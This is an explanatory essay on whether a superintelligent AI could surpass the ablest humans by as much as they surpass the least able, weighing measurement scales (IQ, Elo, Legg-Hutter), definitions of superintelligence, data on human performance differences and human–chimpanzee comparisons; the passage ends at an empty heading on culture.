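# Could one artificial intelligence surpass the best humans by as much as the best humans surpass the least able?

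## What is being claimed, and how could such a margin be measured?

Superintelligence is the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and one argument for taking it seriously starts from the differences among people. Suppose that two managers run the same firm in turn, with the same staff, money and customers. Under the first, orders go out late and the firm loses money. The second, who is far more capable, sees which products to drop, fixes the ordering and makes the firm profitable. If one person can exceed another by so much, an AI running the firm might exceed the better manager by as much again, or by much more, and it might do so in chemistry and law as well as in business.

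Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, put rough numbers on a version of this idea in a podcast debate, Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). He estimated that the rocket company SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as the older aerospace firm Boeing, and guessed that superintelligent systems in charge of the same kind of work might outpace SpaceX by a similar factor. The two companies differ in much besides their managers, so the fivefold gap is weak evidence about the managers themselves. But the example shows the form of the whole argument, which takes a gap between people and adds a gap of the same size above the best of them.

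### The steps of the argument

The argument needs four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

1. People differ greatly in what they can achieve.
2. Nothing makes the ablest human being the upper limit.
3. One system could have the lead in many domains.
4. The lead would show in results.

Kokotajlo argues from the spread of human performance that ability does not stop at the human level. In some kinds of work, most professionals take about the same time, a few take half as long, and a very few take a quarter as long. With a spread like this, it would be a strange coincidence if the best person observed so far were just below the limit of what is possible. If the best performers were instead bunched together, that would suggest a limit close by. This is a fair reason to expect some room above the best person, though it gives no estimate of how much. *How smart could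 a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the same claim differently, pointing out that physical law permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and copy themselves.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and Kokotajlo's opponent in the debate, thinks that chess has misled people here. Human chess players are held back by limited computing ability, which machines have plenty of. In writing, people are held back mostly by a lack of knowledge that only experience of the world supplies, and there may be a limit to how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo grants that limits on performance vary by field, and supposes that the world's best plumber may be only twice as fast as a typical one.

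*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* challenges the claim about many domains. It rejects the picture of AI moving along one line from below human level to above it, and expects machines to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain. Pooling the skills of specialists would widen the range of tasks they can do well, but would not by itself raise the level of performance on each task much above that of the best specialist. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle many different domains, explains that a well-run team in which everyone does what they do best is good at more things than any one person could be, but is only about as good at each as its best member.

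Narayanan argues that results depend on many stages of work. A surgeon who operates twice as fast changes little in a hospital where everything else takes as long as before. Kokotajlo replies that firms can sometimes work around a slow stage, and that the comparison of SpaceX with Boeing covers the whole process, including the slow stages.

### "As much again" has more than one meaning

If the worst manager scores 1 and the best scores 10, an AI that leads the best manager by the same difference (9 points) scores 19, and one that leads by the same ratio (ten to one) scores 100. Saying only that the AI would be "as far above" the best person could mean either. Kokotajlo's factor of five is a claim about ratios.

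Some scales support only one of the two readings, because a ratio needs a true zero. Most test scores lack one, unlike money and time. If we add 100 to every score, the managers score 101 and 110, though nothing about them has changed. The equal difference now gives 119, which is the old 19 plus 100. The equal ratio gives 119.8, which is 19.8 on the old scale instead of the original 100. Differences also have problems, as a few invented cases show.

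| What the number counts | Least able | Ablest | AI ahead by an equal difference | AI ahead by an equal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished in a ten-hour day | 1 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| Hours needed for one job | 10 | 1 | −8 (impossible) | 0.1, or six minutes |
| Share of decisions that go wrong | 50% | 5% | −40% (impossible) | 0.5% |

The top two rows describe the same two workers. An AI ahead of the better worker by an equal difference would need about 32 minutes per job if the difference is measured in jobs per day, but would have to finish eight hours before it starts if the difference is measured in hours. A ratio gives the same result in jobs or hours, but the bottom row shows that ratios don't always solve the problem. If one counts right decisions instead of wrong ones, the ablest person scores 95% and the least able 50%, a ratio of 1.9, and an AI ahead by that ratio would have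 to be right 180% of the time.

### Why "IQ 1,000" has no meaning

IQ, the intelligence quotient, gives a person's place in a population rather than an amount of ability, though it looks like the natural scale for such a claim. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and from these correlations they extract a common factor, which they call g. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, quotes the psychologist Arthur Jensen's description of intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". An IQ test estimates g from a mixture of problems. The average score is 100, and each standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread around an average, counts for 15 points. An IQ of 130 therefore means that a person did better than about 98 people in 100, not that they have 30%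 more ability than average. Because test makers fit the scores to a bell curve, the steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are equal in points but may not represent equal amounts of ability.

IQ began as a ratio. Early testers divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. This breaks down for adults, since a mental age of 400, for example, has no clear meaning.

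An IQ score expresses a person's rank in a population, so it loses its meaning beyond the highest rank. On a bell curve, the highest-ranked of the roughly eight billion people alive would be about 6.3 SDs above the average, with an IQ near 195. An IQ of 300 would occur in one person in 10^40. An IQ of 1,000 is 60 SDs above the average and would occur in roughly one person in 10^784, a population that could never exist. That score therefore matches no real person's rank, and it doesn't show what someone who had it could do that someone with an IQ of 195 could not.

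A test designed for humans may not measure the same thing in another kind of mind. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works very well for people. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. A machine might instead score highly while having few of the abilities that accompany a high score in people. Tests also run out of hard questions. Burden notes that two candidates who both score 99% may have quite different abilities if the test distinguishes poorly between strong performers, the group that matters for this question.

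### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which chess organisations use, avoids part of this trouble. It rests on games between players, so it can place people and machines in one list without asking how either thinks. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, and a win counts 1 and a draw ½, then for player A

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

In the Elo system, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, a lead of 400 to 0.91, and a lead of 800 to 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so equal differences in rating correspond to equal ratios of odds. On this scale, the claim that a machine surpasses the best humans by as much as they surpass the weakest has one clear meaning. If a weak player is rated 1,000 and a champion 2,800, the weak player can expect about one point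 from 31,600 games against the champion, and the champion could expect the same against a machine rated 4,600. Nobody has to play all those games to measure the gap, because players of intermediate strength link the two ends of the scale.

Elo has no true zero, so it makes no sense to call a player rated 2,800 "twice as good" as one rated 1,400. A rating also applies to only one game and one pool of players. A chess rating doesn't measure skill at Go, let alone at running a firm, where no two managers ever face the same market from the same position. And a game may have little headroom, meaning little distance between the best human performance and the best possible. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine, however powerful, could gain a lead over a careful child.

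A single rating also treats strength as a single quantity. Burden asks how to judge a chess program such as IBM's Deep Blue if it could beat the world champion but lose to an amateur. The formula would still give the program a rating, but that rating would poorly predict its results against both the champion and the amateur.

### The Legg-Hutter score

A scale for general ability, the capacity to learn and solve problems across many domains, would have to cover every task. Legg and Hutter tried to write one down. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and an agent can be a person, an animal or a program. An environment is any task in which the agent acts, observes what follows and receives rewards, which add up to at most 1. The agent's score is a weighted sum over all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate:

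Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

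In principle, the score can rank any agent against any other. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. Deep Blue also scores very low, below a crude program that only tracks which actions have been rewarded, because Deep Blue can't exploit any pattern outside chess. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, scores highest. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank. They suspect that people may not score so far above some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialized for the human senses.

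Nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure finds K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs as test environments and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and called the task "not straightforward".

A deeper problem is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the machine that runs it. Changing the machine shifts a measure of complexity by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that its effect on the ranking of agents has no such limit. For any computable way of behaving, however silly, they construct a reference machine that gives great weight to a world in which any departure from that behaviour brings zero reward forever. An agent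 that behaves this way can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score when scored with a suitable machine of this kind, while AIXI, built around one such machine and scored with another, can get arbitrarily close to the minimum. These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for very capable agents. They may be right, but there is still no agreed way to decide which machines are natural.

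The weighting also has critics. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments of at most 100 bits determine almost all of the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski welcome the link between intelligence and success in decisions but know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. A firm with its staff, rivals and customers surely takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so the difference between the two managers, one ruinous and the other superb, would hardly change the score. The score also has a maximum. If the ablest person had more than half of it, no machine could double that person's score, whatever its effect on the firm's profits.

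### Competing definitions of superintelligence

Anyone who defines superintelligence chooses, openly or not, whom the machine must beat and by how much. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good compared the machine with the cleverest humans. It had to far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", but Good put no number on "far". He added that designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines.

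The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), likewise defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* lists the three forms he distinguishes. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Collective superintelligence joins many lesser minds into a system that outperforms any existing group. Quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person, and better. Corporations come closest to the collective form, though Bostrom reserves that term for something much more powerful than any present organisation. Speed is the easiest to measure, because time has a true zero and ratios of speeds are therefore meaningful. However, the abler of the two managers is presumably not just a faster version of the other, and the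 quality form comes closest to describing the difference between them.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define human-level AGI as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, across virtually all domains of human activity. Because one ASI may consist of millions of running copies, they compare it with a large group instead of a single person. They use the Legg-Hutter score as a guide to what general ability means and do not try to compute it.

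They also restrict the experts to the technology of 2010. People can do more with better tools, so human performance changes as technology improves. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI first and let it solve the problem. Narayanan concludes instead that AI shouldn't be compared with humans who lack technology, and that an AI people use as a tool adds to human intelligence. Fixing the year makes the comparison definite, but an AI that beats experts with 2010 technology could still be no better than people using the tools available when it is built.

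The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, comes nearest to stating the margin in terms of differences between humans. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an ASI as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, surpasses the best humans by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional. Kokotajlo had set a less strict standard in the debate six months earlier, when he required an AI to be only slightly better than the best humans at every relevant task.

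The group measures the lead in standard deviations (SDs). It imagines drawing an unlimited number of people, as if from parallel Earths, until the AI has a percentile among them, then converts that percentile into SDs on a bell curve. The median is zero, so if the best human is at 4.75 SDs, about one in a million, an ASI must be at three times that, 14.25 SDs, or roughly one in 10^46. This method avoids the problem that makes "IQ 1,000" meaningless, which is that too few people exist to define it, but it depends heavily on the shape of the curve in a region where no one has ever been observed. Oddly, if human biology sets a firm ceiling on some ability, a machine slightly above that ceiling would outrank everyone who could ever be drawn. Its score in SDs would be infinite, and it would count as superintelligent at that task however small its lead.

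The gap is measured from the median professional, so it also depends on how selective the profession is. A profession that admits only strong candidates has a high median, which makes the gap to its best members small and the bar for the machine low. To keep the bar steady, the AI Futures Project uses the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained for the job.

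The original comparison uses the gap between the least able person and the ablest, while the AI Futures rule uses twice the gap between the median person and the ablest. The two agree only when the median lies halfway between the extremes. On the scale from 1 to 10, a median of 5.5 gives the best manager a lead of 4.5, and adding twice that lead to the best manager's score puts the AI at 19, the same score as under the original comparison. The AI Futures rule requires a score of 26 if the median is 2 but only 14 if the median is 8, although the worst and best managers' scores are the same in both cases.

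## How wide is the range of ability among people?

An AI that surpassed the best humans by as much as they surpass the least able would be a small advance if people differ little in ability, and an enormous one if they differ a lot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the differences are small. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he describes the everyday scale of intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He replaces it with a longer line, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end.

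Yudkowsky's reason is that the village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same brain. Each has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein may owe his lead to a few minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs from both much more in design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky reserves that place for minds like the planet-sized computers of science fiction, though he admits that drawing conclusions from fiction is a fallacy. His better reason for leaving space above Einstein is that the human brain is poorly suited to physics. Evolution shaped it for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

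Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts disputes that the least able and the best humans are close in ability. In *The range of human intelligence*, the group compares people by what they can do and finds a wide range. On most tasks, some people can do nothing at all, and others are spread between them and the world champion. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for the champion. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile in about a quarter of the time mediocre runners need, although both groups have the same kind of body.

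Yudkowsky is measuring differences in design and AI Impacts is measuring differences in performance, so both can be right. A small difference in design can make a large difference in performance, as when one wrong character stops a computer program from running. The claim that a machine could surpass the best manager by as much as the best surpasses the worst is about performance, so the relevant evidence is about what people produce.

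### Measurements of human differences

The psychologist David Wechsler tried to measure the range of human capacities in 1935. He collected some ninety sets of data on groups of about 200 to nearly 100,000 people, including 96,239 American soldiers. These groups were closer to the whole population than any profession is, though armies also turn people away. For each capacity, he ranked the people, took the second and the 999th in every thousand, and divided the larger value by the smaller. William Stephenson's 1936 review of Wechsler's book, *The Range of Human Capacities*, lists some of the ratios: 1.28 for height, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.44 for body weight, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning test. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than is commonly believed. He thought a genius has only slightly more capacity than other very able people, but that this slight advantage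 leads to vastly greater output.

Stephenson accepted the ratios for physical traits but doubted the mental ones. He reported that on a two-hour intelligence test for entrance to University College London, the people at the same two ranks scored 50 and 400, a ratio of eight, even though university candidates are a more selected group than soldiers. With a longer test and a wider range of people, the ratio could reach the hundreds, because the slowest would still answer almost nothing. Wechsler's list also includes a ratio of 2.30 for IQ, but that ratio means little because the IQ scale has no true zero. This objection doesn't apply to the ratio for sorting cards if it compares speeds, but sorting cards is simple work.

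Workers' output varies more in more complex jobs. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) expressed the standard deviation of output among workers in the same occupation as a percentage of their average output. It was about 19% in jobs of low complexity, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in the most complex jobs, and considerably larger in sales. Hunter and colleagues adjusted for measurement error and for the narrower spread that results when employers reject or dismiss people who would do badly. But their figures still don't cover people who would never try to enter the occupation.

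In the simplest jobs, a worker one standard deviation (SD) above the average produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one SD below it (119 against 81, where the average is 100). In the most complex jobs, the ratio is 2.8 (148 against 52). If output in those jobs followed a bell curve, a worker three SDs above the average, roughly the best in 740, would produce 2.4 times the average. But the bell curve can't be accurate at the low end, because it implies negative output for anyone more than 2.1 SDs below the average.

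Counts of research papers show much larger differences, even among people who already work in research. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley, who later promoted eugenics, studied the staff of research laboratories and university departments. According to AI Impacts, he found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In a typical distribution that Zener (1968) describes, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, so the ratio between the top and the bottom has no finite value. Shockley also observed that the best researchers were likely to earn only 50–100% more than the average.

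O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, looked for the same inequality in 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They tested whether a bell curve or a power law fitted each sample better. Under a power law, each time the level of output doubles, the number of people who reach it falls by the same factor, so extreme performers are far more common than under a bell curve. The power law fitted better in 186 samples. Among 25,006 agricultural scientists, a bell curve predicts that about 35 would have ten or more papers, but 460 did. Across all 54 fields of research, the top 1% of authors produced 10% of the output, or ten times the average per person, and the top 5% produced 26%.

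These people, too, were highly selected. Researchers entered the sample only if they had published in one of their field's top five journals within a nine-and-a-half-year period, and most entertainers entered it through an award nomination. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the lopsided curves may result from how performance was measured. They list seven conditions a measure must meet to show how job performance varies, including that it reflects a worker's behaviour and combines several kinds of behaviour. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, highlights their demonstration of what happens when a sample contains only the upper tail of a bell curve.

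The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve exactly, and that a study admits only people more than two SDs above the average. About 73% of those admitted lie between 2 and 2.5 SDs, 21% between 2.5 and 3, and 6% beyond 3. A chart of this group falls steeply from left to right instead of forming a bell. O'Boyle and Aguinis also compared only two curves, and the better of two can still fit badly. Whichever curve is right, their counts show that some published researchers write ten times as many papers as the average author, but they don't establish that those researchers are ten times as able.

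### Shockley's eight steps

Shockley had an explanation for how modest differences in ability could produce such large differences in output. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, an ecologist's blog post, lists the steps that he thought a researcher must complete to publish a paper: find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal demands. If p1 is the chance of completing the first step, p2 the second, and so on, then

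rate of publication ∝ p1 × p2 × … × p8

A person who is 50% better than average at each of the eight steps publishes about 26 times as much as the average person (1.5^8). Someone with half the average ability at one step publishes half as much as they otherwise would, and someone who fails completely at any step publishes nothing. The model would explain how the small ratios Wechsler found for simple capacities are compatible with the large ratios found for research.

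The multiplicative model also predicts the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Output itself then follows a lognormal curve, with most people at the low end and a few far above them, as Shockley found. If the eight abilities were independent, only one researcher in 256 would be above the median in all of them. The correlations behind g suggest that all-round ability is more common than that.

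A machine would need to be only about a third better than the best researcher at each of the eight steps to publish ten times as much, the ratio that Shockley often found within a laboratory, because 1.33^8 is roughly 10. If the most productive researcher falls 20% short of the best specialist at each step, a machine could publish about six times as much as that researcher by only matching the specialists. A team of those specialists could do the same, so this advantage over one person is not necessarily an advantage over an organisation.

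The table shows how much these results depend on the assumptions. Each number is the machine's output as a multiple of the best person's.

| Machine's lead at each step | All eight steps multiply | Seven steps multiply, but the machine is a tenth as good at the eighth | Steps take time, and the times add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 26 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
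| 100% | 256 | 13 | 2 |

The last column matters for a business. Advantages at each step multiply when a failure at any step can waste all the earlier work. When every step succeeds and only takes time, a machine that works 50% faster throughout finishes 50% more jobs, however many steps there are. Most firms presumably do both kinds of work.

The chance of completing a step also can't exceed 100%. If the best researcher already completes each step nine times in ten, a machine that never failed would publish only 2.3 times as much from the same number of attempts. To surpass the researcher by more than that, the machine would have to make more attempts or write better papers, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality.

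The evidence for the model is thin. According to Zener, Shockley deduced the independent factors from the shape of the curve, and Zener's own method for counting them works only if one assumes how each factor varies. Other processes produce similar curves. Readers of the blog post raised the best known of these, cumulative advantage, in which an early success brings money and collaborators that make the next success easier. Two equally able researchers could then differ widely in output because one had a lucky start. To the extent that this happens, differences in output exaggerate differences in ability, and the twenty-sixfold gap is a poor guide to what a slightly better mind would achieve.

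### Why similar brains perform so differently

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, suggests how people could differ widely in ability without differing in design. The analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some travel at hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have faults such as a broken fuel tank. Repairing one might take an afternoon, because the finished design already exists. An inventor whose first car moves at two miles per hour has no such design, and may be two centuries from matching the fast ones.

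Harmful mutations could produce the same pattern in brains. New ones arise every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. Suppose that mutation damages one in every 100,000 copies of a gene each generation, and that carriers of a damaged copy leave 1% fewer children. Damaged copies will accumulate until they make up about one in 1,000, when selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them. If this happens in many genes, people will always differ in how many damaged copies they carry. The resulting differences in ability depend on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does. They would be the same size whether the brain's design were easy or nearly impossible to improve.

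Grace disputes the inference that AI must pass from the level of the least able person to that of the most able almost at once because their brains are so similar. In chess and Go, machines took decades to cover that range. Her argument requires only that mutations alone could create a wide range of ability, and she offers no genetic data on how much of the actual range they explain. She adds that a dead brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI matched the ability of a dead brain long ago without any sign that it would soon overtake living ones. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and took this as support for her point that how similar two brains look tells us little about how well they work.

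Training is another cause, and the figures for output rarely separate it from ability. A chess champion has practised for many more years than a beginner. A reader commenting on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) suggests that learning could create such a gap between similar brains because experts recognise patterns that spare them most of the search. A player who considers 30 moves in every position must examine 24.3 million sequences to look five moves ahead, while one who immediately sees which three moves deserve attention examines 243. AI Impacts says it does not know how much of the difference in output comes from general ability and how much from learning or non-intellectual skills.

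Alexander thinks that even if mutations make people differ, they don't explain why the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person isn't still immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. One answer he considers is that people may play chess with a brain built for other purposes, like a child whose powerful computer is locked to a single building game and who must build a slow calculator from the game's blocks. Good players would be those who can use more of the brain's underlying power. This fits chess and mental arithmetic, but not driving, which relies on seeing and moving. By 2017, self-driving cars had spent some time at skill levels between those of the worst and best human drivers, which Alexander took as a sign that human driving ability also varies widely.

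Alexander also considers that a machine's uneven abilities may average out somewhere within the human range, which would make that range look wider than it is. He is surprised that the average would land there so often. One of his readers replied that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance.

It seems to Alexander that the data fit best if humans are so far above other animals that a partly impaired human brain can lose much of its ability and still be well above them. He illustrates this with a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far cleverer than the chimpanzee, yet the range among humans is fifteen times the gap between the chimpanzee and the mouse. Alexander invented these numbers to show that the pattern is possible, so they can't show whether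 it is real.

### What the range implies about the space above it

A narrow range of human ability would mean that small variations on one design give similar results. It would leave open whether a different design could far surpass Einstein. A wide range gives some support to the argument for a superior machine, because it shows that brains that are physically almost the same can perform very differently, so a machine would not have to be unimaginably strange to outperform people.

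How much room the human range implies above the ablest person depends on where the differences come from. If they come mostly from faults and lack of practice, they show how far people fall below the best that a human brain can do, and the ablest person may already be close to that limit. Even then, there is probably some room left, because everyone carries harmful mutations. Suppose that people carry 100 relevant mutations on average, scattered at random and equally damaging. The standard deviation of that number is then 10, so a person with none would be ten standard deviations above average in ability, further than anyone alive.

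Alexander mentions a much larger estimate by the physicist Stephen Hsu, who calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 SDs above the average. Coin tosses show how such a number can arise. Ten thousand tosses give 5,000 heads on average, with an SD of 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 SDs above the average, while the luckiest of eight billion people would get only about 5,300. If ability depends on thousands of genetic differences that work like the tosses, most of the possible range above the average lies beyond anyone who has ever lived. But this assumes that the effects of those differences keep adding up far outside the observed range. We also can't tell from a figure of 100 SDs, or from an IQ of 1,000, what such a person could do.

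The upper end of the distribution is more informative than its total width, since a range can be wide just because it reaches down to zero. Kokotajlo's argument requires that the best performers become gradually rarer as performance rises, instead of clustering below a limit. The number of papers per researcher follows this pattern, which is some evidence against a limit just above the most productive researchers, though luck and cumulative advantage would produce the same pattern. Grace thinks AI will probably far surpass human abilities, but she does not see how the similarity of human brains supports that conclusion.

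## What does the difference between humans and chimpanzees show?

Differences among people come from small variations on one brain design, so they are weak evidence of what another design could do. The usual evidence for that is the comparison with chimpanzees. The two species had a common ancestor about six million years ago and still have similar brains, but only humans have landed on the Moon. If a fairly small change produced that difference, a further change might produce a mind as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

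Yudkowsky (2013) gives a detailed version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He thinks most of the difference lies in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a bigger ape brain were enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He also uses brain size as evidence against the view that every equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying computing power again, which would soon make further progress impractical. Human evolution needed better algorithms and a brain a few times as large, but not one a hundred times as large.

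Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favor using less energy and the brain would shrink. But the brains of human ancestors grew. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and that the benefits of thinking were not falling off sharply as modern humans evolved. However, the benefits here are surviving offspring, which are a poor guide to skill in physics or business. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that the pressure for bigger brains has since weakened.

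*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that intelligence is not a single quantity and that progress can run into bottlenecks. Both were also true of animals, yet a clear gap still opened between humans and chimpanzees.

### How different are the brains?

A human brain has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, three times that of a chimpanzee, according to *How Primate Brains Differ From Humans*, by the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB). Yudkowsky puts the ratio at about four. Neuron counts differ by a similar factor. Common estimates are 86 billion for a human and 28 billion for a chimpanzee.

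The human prefrontal cortex, a region linked to planning and decisions, also shows more connectivity than that of chimpanzees or macaques in scans described in BBC Science Focus' *We’ve finally discovered how your brain differs from a chimp’s*. Scientific American's *Human Intelligence Secrets Revealed by Chimp Brains* reports that human brains expand about twice as much as chimpanzee brains in the first few years of life, mostly through new connections between cells.

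Brain size alone explains little of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Some people have a brain no larger than a chimpanzee's because of a developmental disorder, and they still far outperform chimpanzees. Yudkowsky notes that other people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent. The comparison with AI therefore depends on improvements in design, and giving an AI three times as many processors would not by itself produce a gain like the one from ape to human.

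### What small children do better than apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) looked for where the human advantage begins. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year and had no schooling. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a reward hidden under a cup while the cups changed places, and others were social, such as following a person's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by about as much on the physical tasks as on the social ones.

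| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward (one of the physical tasks) | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and perceptions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

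The last three rows average to the overall social score, so learning from a demonstration accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead over chimpanzees in the social tasks. Each participant had only three trials of learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised early skills for learning from others, which children use to learn the rest of their culture's knowledge. They also mention that the human speciality may instead be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, since the children did better than the apes at three of the four tasks about causes.

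The percentages don't measure how far apart the species are. On many tasks, guessing alone gives a score of a third or a half. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children's minds were still developing fast. The physical tasks may also be poor at detecting differences between species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and five baboons. The monkeys scored about as well as the apes, whose brains are larger even relative to their bodies. Chimpanzees beat macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. Even birds do well, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Schmitt and colleagues warn that tests built around human skills may underestimate both what other primates can do and how much species differ. If a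 test hardly separates macaques from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and children are weak evidence that the two reason equally well.

### Do chimpanzees have better memories?

One well-known experiment seems to show that chimpanzees are better than people at a basic mental task. In 2007, the Japanese researchers Inoue and Matsuzawa compared three mother-infant pairs of chimpanzees with nine university students, as Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* reported. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu succeeded about 79% of the time, and none of the students came close.

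Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students had not practised. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise, and both matched Ayumu. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, adds that the psychologists Cook and Wilson later trained two students to beat Ayumu. Despite this evidence, the claim that chimpanzees have better memories than humans still appears in arguments about AI.

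Other estimates of chimpanzee working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, depend on the task. According to Collins, a review by Read, Manrique and Walker, *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, puts it at about two items, which is typical of a child of four or five and below an adult's capacity. In a 2019 experiment, chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already opened. They performed like seven-year-old children, according to SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, and the best remembered at least four items, as The Conversation reported. Human adults probably have better working memory than chimpanzees, but the difference is modest compared with that between the sticks chimpanzees use to catch termites and the rockets humans have sent to the Moon.

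### How much of the gap comes from culture?

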